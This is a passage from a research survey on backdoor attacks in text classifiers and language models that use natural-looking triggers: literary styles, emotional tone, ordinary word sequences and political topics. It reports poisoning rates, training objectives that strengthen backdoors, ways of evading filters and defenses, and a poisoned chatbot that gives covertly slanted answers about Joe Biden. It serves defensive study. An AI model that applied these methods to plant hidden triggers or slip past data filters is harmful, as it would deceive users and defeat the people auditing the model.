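| Bible | 91.5 → 94.5 | 50.5 → 96.0 | 69.0 → 96.5 | 92.5 → 93.0 |
| Poetry | 92.0 → 96.5 | 10.5 → 73.5 | 87.5 → 97.0 | 84.5 → 92.5 |
| Shakespeare | 81.5 → 96.5 | 11.0 → 94.0 | 74.5 → 96.0 | 76.0 → 95.0 |
| Informal | 59.0 → 85.5 | 8.0 → 90.5 | 69.0 → 73.0 | 65.0 → 82.5 |
| Legal | 58.0 → 99.5 | 2.0 → 63.0 | 64.0 → 99.0 | 70.5 → 82.5 |
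| Structure | 86.5 → 99.5 | 1.5 → 94.0 | 64.5 → 90.0 | 77.5 → 97.0 |

With ordinary training, most styles barely worked on LLaMA-3.1 but worked fairly well on the other three models. The added objective raised success by about 30 points on average, but much of that gain came from LLaMA-3.1. The average gain on the other three models was about 17 points.

Wei and colleagues explain the weak results by the way language models learn. Training adjusts a model to make each token of the desired reply more probable, and the ordinary objective averages over all the tokens. For a normal answer of n tokens followed by an addition of m tokens, it is

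loss = −(1/(n + m)) · [ Σ log p(answer tokens) + Σ log p(added tokens) ].

If the answer has 190 tokens and the addition has 10, the addition supplies one in twenty terms of the training loss. Most of the training signal teaches the model to write a better answer, which is unrelated to the backdoor. The part that teaches the trigger is probably even smaller, because after the first few words of the addition, the model can predict the rest without using the style of the request. The model then learns the link between style and addition mainly at the point where it either stops or continues.

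The added objective averages over the added tokens separately, so a long answer no longer dilutes them. It also penalizes the model for making those tokens likely after an ordinary request. Only someone who controls the training can use this objective. A supplier who trains and publishes an adapter can do so, but an attacker who only slips poisoned examples into someone else's dataset cannot.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, however, because the rare word "cf" succeeded 98.5% of the time on LLaMA-3.1 with ordinary training and the same short addition. The weak signal was enough to teach the model an obvious cue but not a subtle one. ChatGPT's unnamed style also did poorly, succeeding 6.5% of the time on LLaMA-3.1 and no more than 54.0% on any model. Alpaca instructions are short, so they leave little room for such a style to show.

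Some of the improved figures also look unstable. In a later experiment, apparently with the same objective, Wei and colleagues trained each combination ten times. On LLaMA-3.1, Poetry and Structure averaged 73.50% and 92.45%, close to the values in the table. Bible averaged 68.35%, compared with 96.0% in the table, and Informal averaged 49.30%, compared with 90.5%. An attacker who trains the adapter can repeat the training and publish the best result, so this variation hinders them less than it would an attacker who only supplies data.

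The backdoors also worked on a task the models were not trained on. When the researchers gave support tickets to the four models trained on Alpaca, the Bible-style trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time on every model, although some of the other backdoors also fired on many ordinary tickets.

### Emotion as a trigger

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses emotional tone, rather than a literary or professional style, as the trigger. Its attack, Paraesthesia, uses a psychological model that places emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Splitting each scale in two gives four kinds of tone: hostile (unpleasant, high arousal), cold (unpleasant, low arousal), enthusiastic (pleasant, high arousal) and humble (pleasant, low arousal).

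A language model rewrites each chosen instruction in the target tone. To keep the task the same, the researchers generate several versions and compare each with the original using a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They look for a version above a similarity threshold but keep the closest one if none reaches it, so the rewrite may not preserve the original meaning.

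The attacker in this study only supplies data and uses no special training objective. The poisoned examples replace the normal answer with one fixed reply. On Alpaca, 364 poisoned instructions out of about 36,400 were enough. The table shows attack success rates (%) at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 99.55 | 99.30 | 99.75 | 99.60 |
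| AG's News (topics) | 100 | 99.95 | 100 | 98.25 |
| TREC (question types) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The TREC result required only 55 poisoned questions. On AG's News, halving the poisoning rate to 0.5% still gave an attack success rate of at least 99.90% on seven models. Clean accuracy mostly stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor, though Mistral's fell from 95.30% to 90.20% on AG's News.

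These rates are no higher than those of some simpler triggers. In the same experiments, a fixed statement of the current year at the start of each instruction also succeeded at least 98.6% of the time on Alpaca. Emotional triggers give the attacker more variety, because the triggered inputs do not have to share a sentence or a template.

### Capitals, punctuation and emoji

Angry or excited writing often has capitals, repeated exclamation marks and emoji, so a model might learn these surface cues instead of the emotion. The researchers checked this with 500 Alpaca instructions. They added the cues to neutral instructions and normalized them in emotional ones, for example by reducing a run of exclamation marks to one. The figures are averages over the same four models.

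| Input | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 0.0 |
| Neutral, with capitals | 3.4 |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8 |
| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0 |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3 |
| Emotional rewrite, surface cues normalized | 93.1 |
| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4 |

The 93.1% shows that the backdoor does not need these cues, which is much stronger evidence for an abstract trigger than any available for "betwixt". But the researchers go too far when they say that surface features alone cannot activate the backdoor. All three together activated it nearly half the time on average, and 65.6% of the time on Qwen2.5, so the models learned the emoji and punctuation as well as the tone.

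Normalizing the surface also leaves the vocabulary unchanged. The published rewrites contain swear words, "NOW" and openings such as "LISTEN HERE", and the controls do not test whether a few such expressions would activate the backdoor by themselves. A short list of angry words is an unlikely explanation, though, because other tones also worked. A cold tone, which gives less reason to shout or swear, succeeded 93.0% of the time in a separate test of 200 instructions, and a humble tone succeeded 98.0% of the time. Emotionally neutral rewrites of the same instructions never activated the backdoor, so machine rewriting alone is not the trigger.

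### What a human reader would notice

Biblical style was hard for people to spot in the 2021 study. Annotators looking for machine-altered sentences scored an F1 of only 15.09 on the restyled reviews, compared with 85.37 on reviews with rare words inserted. The restyled reviews came from STRAP, whose biblical style is often faint. A reader would surely notice more obvious biblical wording, such as "shall be fashioned" in a support ticket.

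Paraesthesia's hostile rewrites are even more conspicuous. One reads "ALRIGHT, LISTEN HERE! Mock up an app for an online shopping experience. NOW!", and another opens with an obscenity before asking for a tweet about online education. Anyone reading these inputs would notice the tone, and a few hundred of them would look out of place in a dataset of neutral, polite instructions.

Readers may notice a tone without suspecting an attack. Support staff routinely receive angry messages, so they would have little reason to connect the anger with a backdoor. Support tickets in a biblical style would be much harder to explain. The humble, cold, legal and informal styles are probably the least conspicuous, depending on where the text appears.

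### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Paraesthesia achieved an attack success rate above 99% on Alpaca by poisoning the training data alone, while most BadStyle triggers failed on LLaMA-3.1 until Wei and colleagues changed the training objective. The choice of model explains only part of this difference, because Paraesthesia also reached 99.50% on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of LLaMA-3.1. On Mistral 7B, which both studies used, Paraesthesia reached 99.60%, while BadStyle's six styles reached between 58.0% and 92.0% with ordinary training.

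BadStyle poisoned a much larger share of the data (20%, compared with 1%) but fewer examples (about 100, compared with 364). A model may need to see an abstract feature in many different texts to learn it, in which case the number of examples matters more than the share. But 55 examples were enough for Paraesthesia on TREC, so a small number does not by itself prevent a style backdoor.

The form of the answer probably matters more. On TREC, the attacker's entire output is a category label. On Alpaca, Paraesthesia's fixed reply replaces the normal answer, so every token of the poisoned reply contributes to training the backdoor. BadStyle's addition comes after a normal answer, where the ordinary training objective gives it little weight. This distinction doesn't always hold, since one published Paraesthesia output completes the task and then adds the fixed reply.

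The triggers also differ in strength. A shouted demand differs more from a neutral instruction than a legal paraphrase does, and the success of "cf" on LLaMA-3.1 shows that an obvious trigger can make up for a diluted target. The scoring methods differ too, but that explains little, since moving Paraesthesia's similarity cutoff within a reasonable range changed its success rate by less than a tenth of a point on any model.

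Neither study trained the same model on the same style with both kinds of answer, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. Together, the results suggest that an attacker who can only supply data can plant a backdoor more easily if it replaces the whole answer, but a user who asks for an app design and gets an unrelated sentence will notice immediately. A short addition to a useful answer is easier to overlook but, at least on some models, much harder for such an attacker to plant.

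## Ordinary words and phrases as triggers

A natural-phrase trigger is a common, fluent word, phrase or sentence that an attacker has linked to a backdoor. Unlike a stylistic trigger, it has fixed wording, or at least a fixed subject, which is usually easier for a model to learn. The attacker relies on the trigger being too ordinary to attract attention, but how ordinary it looks depends on the surrounding text. Triggers range from a sentence unrelated to the rest of the text to a subject the user was going to raise anyway.

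### A fluent sentence in the wrong place

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* uses an ordinary sentence, "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", as a trigger. In one poisoned training example, the sentence opens a film review and reads naturally. In another, it interrupts the phrase "loosely constructed script", where nobody would write it. The sentence is fluent on its own, but whether it is fluent in context depends on where it is inserted.

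The language-model probabilities behind perplexity can express this difference. For a phrase of k tokens w₁ … wₖ that follows a text c, the average surprise per token is

in itself: −(1/k) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

in context: −(1/k) · Σ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

The first value doesn't depend on where the phrase is inserted, but the second rises when the phrase interrupts a sentence or changes the subject. The phrase can also make the words after it harder to predict. For example, "script" is harder to predict after "last weekend". Neither formula measures whether the phrase is true. A remark about a 3D movie may read smoothly in a review of a film that was never released in 3D, but a reader who knows the film would find it odd.

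The researchers inserted the sentence at random positions during training so that the model would react to it anywhere and the attacker could later put it where it read naturally. They trained an LSTM on 10,000 film reviews and tried three versions of the sentence. The longer versions added details such as "with my friends". The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Trigger length | 50 poisoned reviews (0.5%) | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 500 (5%) |
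|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 57.52 | 81.96 | 96.76 | 98.60 |
| 10 words | 72.59 | 90.29 | 98.15 | 99.73 |
| 15 words | 78.44 | 95.47 | 98.32 | 99.40 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the 84.50% that the model reached without a backdoor. A longer sentence helped mainly when there were few poisoned reviews, perhaps because it gave the model more words to recognize. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the whole sentence or only a distinctive part of it, such as "3D movie". The difference affects how often the backdoor would fire by accident.

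### Everyday words in a set order

*ASPIRER* (Yan, Cheng et al., 2024) uses triggers made of several common words in a set order, because a single common word would cause accidental activations. Other words may appear between the trigger words. One trigger uses the adverbs "instantly", "exactly", "frankly" and "perhaps", and another uses the verbs "provide", "explain", "discuss" and "suggest". For a text t₁ … tₘ and trigger words σ₁ … σₙ, the backdoor should fire only if there are positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₙ such that the word at each iⱼ is σⱼ.

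In one scenario, a supplier plants the backdoor in a model, and a company fine-tunes that model and deploys it with a system prompt. A user who has bought the trigger from the supplier can make the model ignore the system prompt. For example, a mathematics tutor that should refuse questions about gardening will answer them.

Without counterexamples in training, models did not learn the full rule, and more than 80% of incomplete or misordered triggers still worked. Adding only counterexamples with missing words reduced this share to about 20%, and adding only misordered ones reduced it to about 10%. Adding both kinds could reduce it to zero. The table shows attack success rates (%) for ordinary words on three 7-billion-parameter models after the company's fine-tuning.

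| Trigger | Mistral | Neural-chat | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adverbs | 99.50 | 96.17 | 92.54 |
| Four adverbs | 96.26 | 94.50 | 99.11 |
| Three verbs | 97.50 | 91.96 | 91.79 |
| Four verbs | 94.82 | 92.45 | 92.22 |

In these tests, at most 6.10% of incomplete or misordered triggers worked, so the models had largely learned both the words and their order. However, the attacker has a great deal of control here because it is the supplier and runs the original training, in which a third of the examples in each batch contained the working trigger.

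The researchers also tested Llama 2 and Phi-3, but only with rare strings such as "cf". Those two models made the most mistakes, and in some tests more than 20% of invalid triggers activated the backdoor. The results for ordinary words may therefore look somewhat better than they would have if those models had been included.

Yan, Cheng and colleagues argue that adverbs and verbs blend into human language, but they inserted these trigger words at random positions. Replacing the rare strings in one of the paper's examples with the adverbs gives "How do instantly I start a vegetable exactly garden on my frankly balcony?" The result reads unnaturally even though every word is ordinary. An attacker could write a more natural sentence around the same trigger words, since the backdoor depends only on their order.

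The attack also became less natural when the researchers adapted it to evade two defenses that randomly alter parts of a prompt, RA-LLM and SmoothLLM. They repeated each verb, for example three times in a row, and padded the request with polite sentences. RA-LLM then detected only 19.60% of the triggered prompts and SmoothLLM only 2.45%, but a human reader would probably notice the repeated verbs.

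### The task instruction as the trigger

A classifier built on a language model often receives each text together with an instruction, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses the wording of that instruction as the trigger. Its attack, ProAttack, gives one wording to some of the training examples that already have the attacker's chosen label, and a different wording to all the others. The model learns to associate the first wording with that label, and later assigns the label to texts that come with that wording but should be labeled differently.

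This trigger fits its context well because an instruction normally appears there. The poisoned examples are also correctly labeled, so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. The table shows attack success rates (%) on two sizes of BERT.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,000 of 6,920 | 14.5% | 100 | 99.92 |
| OLID | 1,000 of 11,915 | 8.4% | 100 | 100 |
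| AG's News | 9,000 of 128,000 | 7.0% | 99.54 | 99.03 |

ProAttack changed clean accuracy by about a point at most. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) reports much worse results from its own run of the attack. With BERT base on AG's News, ProAttack needed 21,200 poisoned examples to reach 99% success, and clean accuracy fell by 11.9 points. Xue, Zhang and Xie were promoting a rival attack and may not have tuned ProAttack as carefully, but the difference is too large to ignore.

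Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack on four models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, with only 16 or 24 training examples per class. Success rates ranged from 83.49% to 100% over five datasets. On SST-2, however, the poisoned models' clean accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower than that of unpoisoned models that also received an instruction. The attack had to poison a large share of these small training sets, such as 10 of the 32 SST-2 examples for GPT-Neo.

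The developer of a deployed classifier usually writes the instruction, and the person submitting a review cannot change it, so an attacker would need access to the instruction as well as the training data. A chatbot would be easier to exploit because its users write their own instructions, but ProAttack's experiments cover only classifiers.

### Names and topics

The trigger fits best when it is what the user wants to talk about. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted backdoors that respond to topics such as Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The attacker chooses a set of requests T, such as all those that discuss Biden, and a hidden instruction p. The backdoored model M should then behave as follows:

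M(x) = the response to x with p added, if x is in T;

M(x) = the ordinary response to x, otherwise.

The model has learned the effect of p from training examples, so nobody has to add p to the user's request. A request to analyze Biden's health care plan gets a negative answer, although the user didn't ask for one. The users are the victims here, and the attacker wants them to activate the backdoor without knowing it, whereas in the attacks described so far the attacker or a customer enters the trigger on purpose.

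Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data of Alpaca 7B, a chatbot trained on 52,000 instructions. They then asked it 200 new questions about each topic and used ChatGPT to classify the tone of the answers. The table shows the percentage of negative answers.

| Topic | Ordinary model | Ordinary model openly told to be negative | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
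| OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 |

The attack needed very few poisoned instructions. With 52, the share of negative answers about Biden was 40%, and with 26 it was 26%. The researchers suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to influence because the model had already been trained on so much text about it.

These percentages are lower than the success rates of other attacks partly because they measure how often the model's answers are negative. A factual question, such as whose vice president Biden was, is hard to answer negatively even if the model recognizes the topic. When explicitly told to be negative, the model that wrote the poisoned answers gave negative answers about Biden 44.0% of the time, almost the same rate as the backdoored model.

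Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to spot without checking outside sources. But the answers got worse. GPT-4's quality rating for those about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10.

The model may have learned to respond to Biden as a topic or just to his name. Most questions about Biden presumably contain the word "Biden", so the results don't show whether a question that only describes him would trigger the backdoor. A separate attack, which trained Alpaca to add a harmless line to Python code, offers some evidence for a broader trigger. The model added the line in 39.6% of its answers to a standard set of Python problems, even though these involved completing code and the poisoned examples involved writing code from instructions. The line appeared in only 3.0% of answers to Java questions, so the model was not responding to programming in general.

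### Training data that never mentions the trigger

Xue and colleagues show that an attacker can write fluent training examples that teach a model to respond to a name or phrase without ever containing it. Searching suspicious training examples for a name that keeps appearing can therefore fail to find the trigger.

They tested 20 triggers. Most were names of people and characters, but some were stock phrases from academic reviewing, such as "needs more experiments". Each attack used 50 poisoned examples, less than 0.4% of the training data. They compared these poisoned examples with ordinary ones that contain the trigger openly. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (%) before and after a series of filters removed suspicious training examples.

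| Trigger | Model and dataset | Trigger visible in training | Trigger hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | RoBERTa base, SST-2 | 97.3 → 14.6 | 93.5 → 88.1 |
| John Wick | Llama 3.2 3B, SST-2 | 96.2 → 17.6 | 87.1 → 56.7 |
| Peter Griffin | Phi-4 14B, SST-2 | over 99 → 23.8 | 94.9 → 91.4 |
| "strong accept paper" | Qwen2.5 3B, OLID | 97.9 → 12.8 | 88.2 → 76.7 |
| "needs more experiments" | Qwen3 14B, OLID | over 99 → 9.5 | 95.3 → 95.2 |

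Over all 20 triggers, the hidden version succeeded at least 56.7% of the time after filtering, compared with at most 47.7% for the visible version. The test favored the defenders because the filters removed the poisoned examples they flagged and kept every clean one. Rarer phrases were easier to filter out when the trigger was visible in training, but hiding the trigger largely removed this difference.

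The attacker must know how the target model splits text into tokens, because the examples don't work on models that split text differently. Xue and colleagues also tested the larger language models only on classification, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a chatbot's open-ended answers.

These filters screened training data, not a deployed model's inputs. The trigger still has to appear in the input to activate the backdoor, so an input filter could easily find "James Bond" if someone knew to look for it. The trigger was also less natural in the experiments than a real mention, because the researchers added it to test texts regardless of subject. By contrast, the questions used to test Alpaca were about Biden.

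### Blocking a phrase once it is known

Once a fixed phrase is known, a filter can find it with a simple text search. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) presents a defense against the fixed-sentence attack that locates the trigger's words. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed phrase is easier to detect because it recurs throughout the poisoned data. Its attack instead uses a language model trained to paraphrase each prompt differently, so, as with a style trigger, there is no single phrase to list.

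The harm to ordinary users depends on what the filter blocks. Deleting "I watched this 3D movie" from a film review leaves the reviewer's opinion intact, even if the reviewer wrote it innocently. A developer who discovers a ProAttack trigger can reword the instruction without affecting users.

Blocking a known ASPIRER trigger as a complete sequence would also stop few ordinary messages. If each of the four verbs appeared in 5% of messages, independently of the others, all four would appear together in about one message in 160,000, and in the right order even less often. Real words cluster, so the true share would be higher. Under the same assumption, blocking every message that contains "explain" would stop one in twenty.

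Finding the sequence is much harder, because 1,000 common words can form nearly a trillion ordered sequences of four. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could make the filter stricter, but when Yan, Cheng and colleagues applied a strict version of ONION, it rejected 99.70% of harmless prompts. They attribute this to words missing from the sample used to set its threshold.

Blocking a trigger does the most harm to normal use when the trigger is a name or topic. A chatbot that rejects every question about Biden avoids giving slanted answers, but it is useless to a student writing about his presidency. Deleting his name would often make the question unanswerable. Yan, Yadav and colleagues tried the milder measure of adding a request for accurate and unbiased answers to each prompt. It had almost no effect on the slanted answers of the backdoored Alpaca. On a backdoored GPT-3.5, it reduced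 negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the 0.5% of a clean model.

Blocking an ordinary word would also affect some groups of users more than others. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "truck", which Americans use routinely but many British people replace with "lorry". Blocking "truck" would therefore mostly inconvenience Americans. It might not stop the attack either, because an attacker who controls the model can use EmbedX to make several different words activate the same backdoor.

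## False successes and accidental activations

A backdoor can have a high attack success rate without working as the attacker intended. Adding a style or structural trigger means rewriting the whole text, and a model with no backdoor may misclassify the rewrite too, so the output the attacker wants may not come from the backdoor. The success rate is also measured only on inputs that contain the trigger, so it stays high even if the backdoor activates on messages that nobody has tampered with.

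### Subtracting the clean model's errors

Shen and colleagues argue that a misclassification is evidence of a backdoor only if the trigger caused it. They give the same rewritten inputs to a model trained on poisoned data and to one trained on clean data, and call the gap between the two results the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = | ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p) |

Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 negative film reviews in a biblical style and the backdoored model labels 95 of them positive, for an attack success rate of 95%. If a clean model, trained without poisoned examples, labels 80 of the same rewrites positive, the backdoor has added only 15 percentage points.

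The real figures for biblical film reviews are almost the same. The table shows BERT's results in percent and the difference in percentage points.

| Trigger and dataset | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, SST-2 | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure, SST-2 | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure, OLID | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Sentence structure, AG's News | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
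| Bible style, SST-2 | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| Bible style, AG's News | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Bible style, hate speech | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |

The structural trigger's success is largely due to the backdoor except on SST-2, where the clean BiLSTM misclassified 47.59% of the paraphrases. Much less of the style trigger's success is due to the backdoor. On hate speech, the attack success rates of backdoored models exceed those of clean models by 0.18 to 4.57 points across four styles and three models. Shen and colleagues put the typical difference at about 1% and conclude that the style attack on this dataset isn't really a backdoor attack.

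The researchers give two reasons for the clean model's errors. First, some rewrites no longer resemble the training data. A perplexity test put 21.1% of the poetry-style film reviews in this group, which could explain at most about a quarter of the clean model's 79.45% error rate for that style. Second, some rewrites change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. For example, any competent classifier should call the restyled sentence "this is the great work of polanski" favorable. The researchers print a few such cases but do not count them.

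The clean model's errors limit how large the difference can be, so a small difference does not always mean that the backdoored model failed to learn the trigger. On film reviews, the Bible backdoor could gain at most about 20 points over the clean model, and it gained nearly 15. On hate speech, it gained only about one of a possible ten points. BERT therefore probably learned the biblical trigger from the film reviews, but there is little sign that it learned it from the hate speech.

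### How far to trust the clean model's rates

Some of the clean rates are surprisingly high. On AG's News, the reported rates are between 80% and 87% for every style and model. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong topics, at most a third of the restyled items would be assigned to the attacker's topic. Either classifiers easily mistake restyled news for the attacker's topic, or the count includes other kinds of error. Many of the figures for backdoored models also match those in the original attack papers to the second decimal. If Shen and colleagues took them from there instead of retraining the models, a difference of a single point means little.

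*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) later tested a style attack on hate speech in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. The attack's success rate was about 0% when the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training data and about 60% when they poisoned 10%. The near-zero rate is further evidence that restyling alone does not fool a clean model nine times out of ten.

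The choice of target label may explain the conflict. Restyling can remove the insults that a classifier relies on, which helps an attacker who wants hateful posts to pass as harmless. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes this effect on a hate-speech dataset full of obvious profanity. The classifier has seen little implicit abuse, so rewording that hides the profanity can evade it without any backdoor. Restyling would rarely make a harmless post look hateful. The difference of about 1% may therefore be right for one set-up but not for hate-speech classifiers in general.

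### Experiments that escape the objection

The objection is weak when the attacker wants the model to produce one particular sentence. In BadStyle, the style attack on chatbots, that sentence is a fixed invitation to visit a website. A clean model would not write it just because a support ticket was in a biblical style. The same is true of the fixed reply in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*.

Other experiments include a suitable comparison. The study that used Joe Biden as a trigger also tested an ordinary model, and the language-order study checked that translation alone did not produce the attacker's output.

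Classification results from large language models still need to have the clean model's rate of accidental matches subtracted. BadStyle's target on AG's News is the label "Technology", which a clean model could give a restyled news item by mistake. An accidental match is less likely on DBPedia, where the target is "Village", one of 14 categories.

### Ordinary tickets that activate the backdoor

A fixed target sentence rules out one kind of false success, but a model that added the attacker's link to every reply would still score 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested their backdoored models on 200 ordinary support tickets. The table shows false activation rates, in percent, for the models they fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions.

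| Trigger | Mistral | LLaMA-3.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shakespeare | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poetry | 3.0 | 5.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Informal | 3.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Structure | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.5 |
| Legal | 11.0 | 73.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Chatbot-rewritten text | 73.5 | 15.0 | 86.5 | 97.5 |
| Rare word "cf" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
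| Fixed sentence | 0.0 | 36.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

On DeepSeek-14B, the backdoor for chatbot-rewritten text fired on 98.5% of triggered tickets and 97.5% of ordinary ones, so the attacker had almost no control over when it fired. The Legal backdoor on LLaMA-3.1 was slightly more selective, at 90.0% and 73.5%. The Bible backdoor on the same model fired on every triggered ticket and only 2.5% of ordinary ones.

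Testing on the training task would have hidden much of this. The Legal backdoor on LLaMA-3.1 fired on 13.0% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and the chatbot-text backdoor on DeepSeek-14B fired on 11.5%. Support tickets may resemble legal or chatbot prose more than Alpaca's short instructions do, so a model that learned to distinguish the trigger style from those instructions may mistake many tickets for triggers.

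Resemblance to the trigger can't explain every accidental activation. Customers presumably don't write the fixed sentence, "I watched this 3D movie.", in support tickets, yet its backdoor fired on 36.5% of the tickets on LLaMA-3.1. The extra training objective may be partly responsible. Although it penalizes accidental activation, adding it raised this trigger's accidental activation rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions from 1.5% to 19.5%. It also raised the trigger's success rate.

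Hidden system prompts caused fewer accidental activations on the strongest model, GPT-4, which never inserted the link into a reply to an ordinary ticket under any of the six style prompts. GPT-3.5 did so on 26.5% of tickets with the Legal prompt and 17.0% with the Poetry prompt. A model that interprets the hidden instruction well is apparently better at detecting when it does not apply.

Even a low rate can expose a backdoor in a busy system. If the backdoor fires on a share q of ordinary inputs, independently of one another, the chance of at least one accident in n inputs is

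1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At a false activation rate of 2.5%, the chance of at least one accidental activation in 100 tickets is 92%. The backdoor could still go undiscovered, because staff may delete a stray link without investigating it. At a rate of 73.5%, they would almost certainly notice the pattern.

### The trade-off between common and rare triggers

*BadNL* (2020), an early study of text backdoors, recommends triggers that overlap little with clean data but contain no low-frequency words. These requirements pull in opposite directions. Let r be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger and a the chance that the backdoor fires when the trigger is there. Then

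false activation rate ≈ r · a.

A reliable backdoor activates almost every time its trigger appears, so a trigger found in 5% of ordinary messages will activate it on nearly 5% of them. This estimate excludes inputs that activate the backdoor without containing the trigger. The attacker can reduce accidental activations by choosing a rarer trigger, but a defender who counts the right feature can then find the trigger by its rarity.

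Part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. Yang and colleagues measure this with the false triggered rate, the attack's success rate on inputs that contain only a piece of the trigger. A long trigger sentence may almost never occur in ordinary text, but people often write pieces like "I have watched this movie last weekend". If 2% of reviews contained such a piece and it worked half the time, 1% of reviews would activate the backdoor.

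An attacker can ease the trade-off by requiring several words to appear together, as ASPIRER does, because common words can form a rare combination. Yang and colleagues did this earlier in their attack, whose code is available as lancopku's *SOS*.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers of one to five words in tool-using language models on 5,000 general requests from Alpaca. One-word triggers fired by accident on 0.8% to 1.2% of the requests, depending on the model, two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. Longer triggers were also more reliable, and the success rate was above 94% in every configuration. General requests may be a lenient test for a specialized agent, whose users might mention the trigger words more often.

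A trigger's meaning matters as well as its frequency. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares the neutral phrase "Tell me seriously" with "fabulous magnificent" as triggers for making models label film reviews positive. Both triggers worked essentially every time. But in the models trained on "fabulous magnificent", a set of words outside the trigger had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the models trained on the neutral phrase. The backdoor had spread to other positive words. A trigger that already suggests the attacker's label fits naturally in a review, but training does little to make the model depend on its exact wording.

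How rare a style is depends on what people use the model for. A backdoor triggered by biblical language would rarely fire on support tickets, but it would fire often in an assistant for a Bible study group. An attacker who publishes a model without knowing who will use it can't choose a suitably rare style in advance.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave like backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these natural backdoors. It defines one as a fixed change to the input that makes an otherwise accurate model misclassify most examples, although a person would still classify them correctly. The study found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, most of which were image classifiers.

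All 14 text classifiers in the collection had natural backdoors. Given access to each model and at most 80 sample texts, a search program found a trigger of at most ten words that changed the model's answer more than 80% of the time. Adding the single word "tomatoes" changed one sentiment model's answer on about 90% of test reviews. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", caused hostile reviews to be classified as favorable, which is less surprising because the words are praise.

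Finding a working trigger does not prove poisoning, because backdoors can also arise naturally. Tao and colleagues trace these natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, where triggers found on three models usually also worked on models with other architectures trained on the same images. Text datasets can have similar biases. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) reports that a backdoor detector flagged three offensive words in a hate-speech dataset, although nobody had planted them.

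Tao and colleagues did not search for natural style or structural triggers in text, but Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues came closer in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts, with each type of fact written in its own sequence of parts of speech. The largest model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time when they replaced key words with antonyms but kept the sequence. When they used a sequence from another type of fact, the rate on otherwise normal prompts fell from 94% to 40%. One model even answered "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", but the largest model gave the expected answer to only 13% of such random-word prompts.

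They also found that this habit could weaken safety training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction typical of its reasoning exercises in front of each one. The wording seems to matter more than the structure here, because replacing words in the instruction with synonyms while keeping the same sequence of parts of speech raised the refusal rate to 35.7%.

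## Why perplexity and outlier-word filters miss these triggers

A backdoor that fires reliably, and seldom by accident, is still useless to the attacker if a filter removes the trigger first. The usual explanation of why structural, stylistic and emotional triggers get through is a short argument:

1. A perplexity threshold scores the fluency of the whole text, and ONION scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the perplexity.
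2. The trigger runs through the whole text instead of sitting in one word.
3. The text is fluent.
4. So the perplexity of the text looks normal, and no single deletion changes it much.

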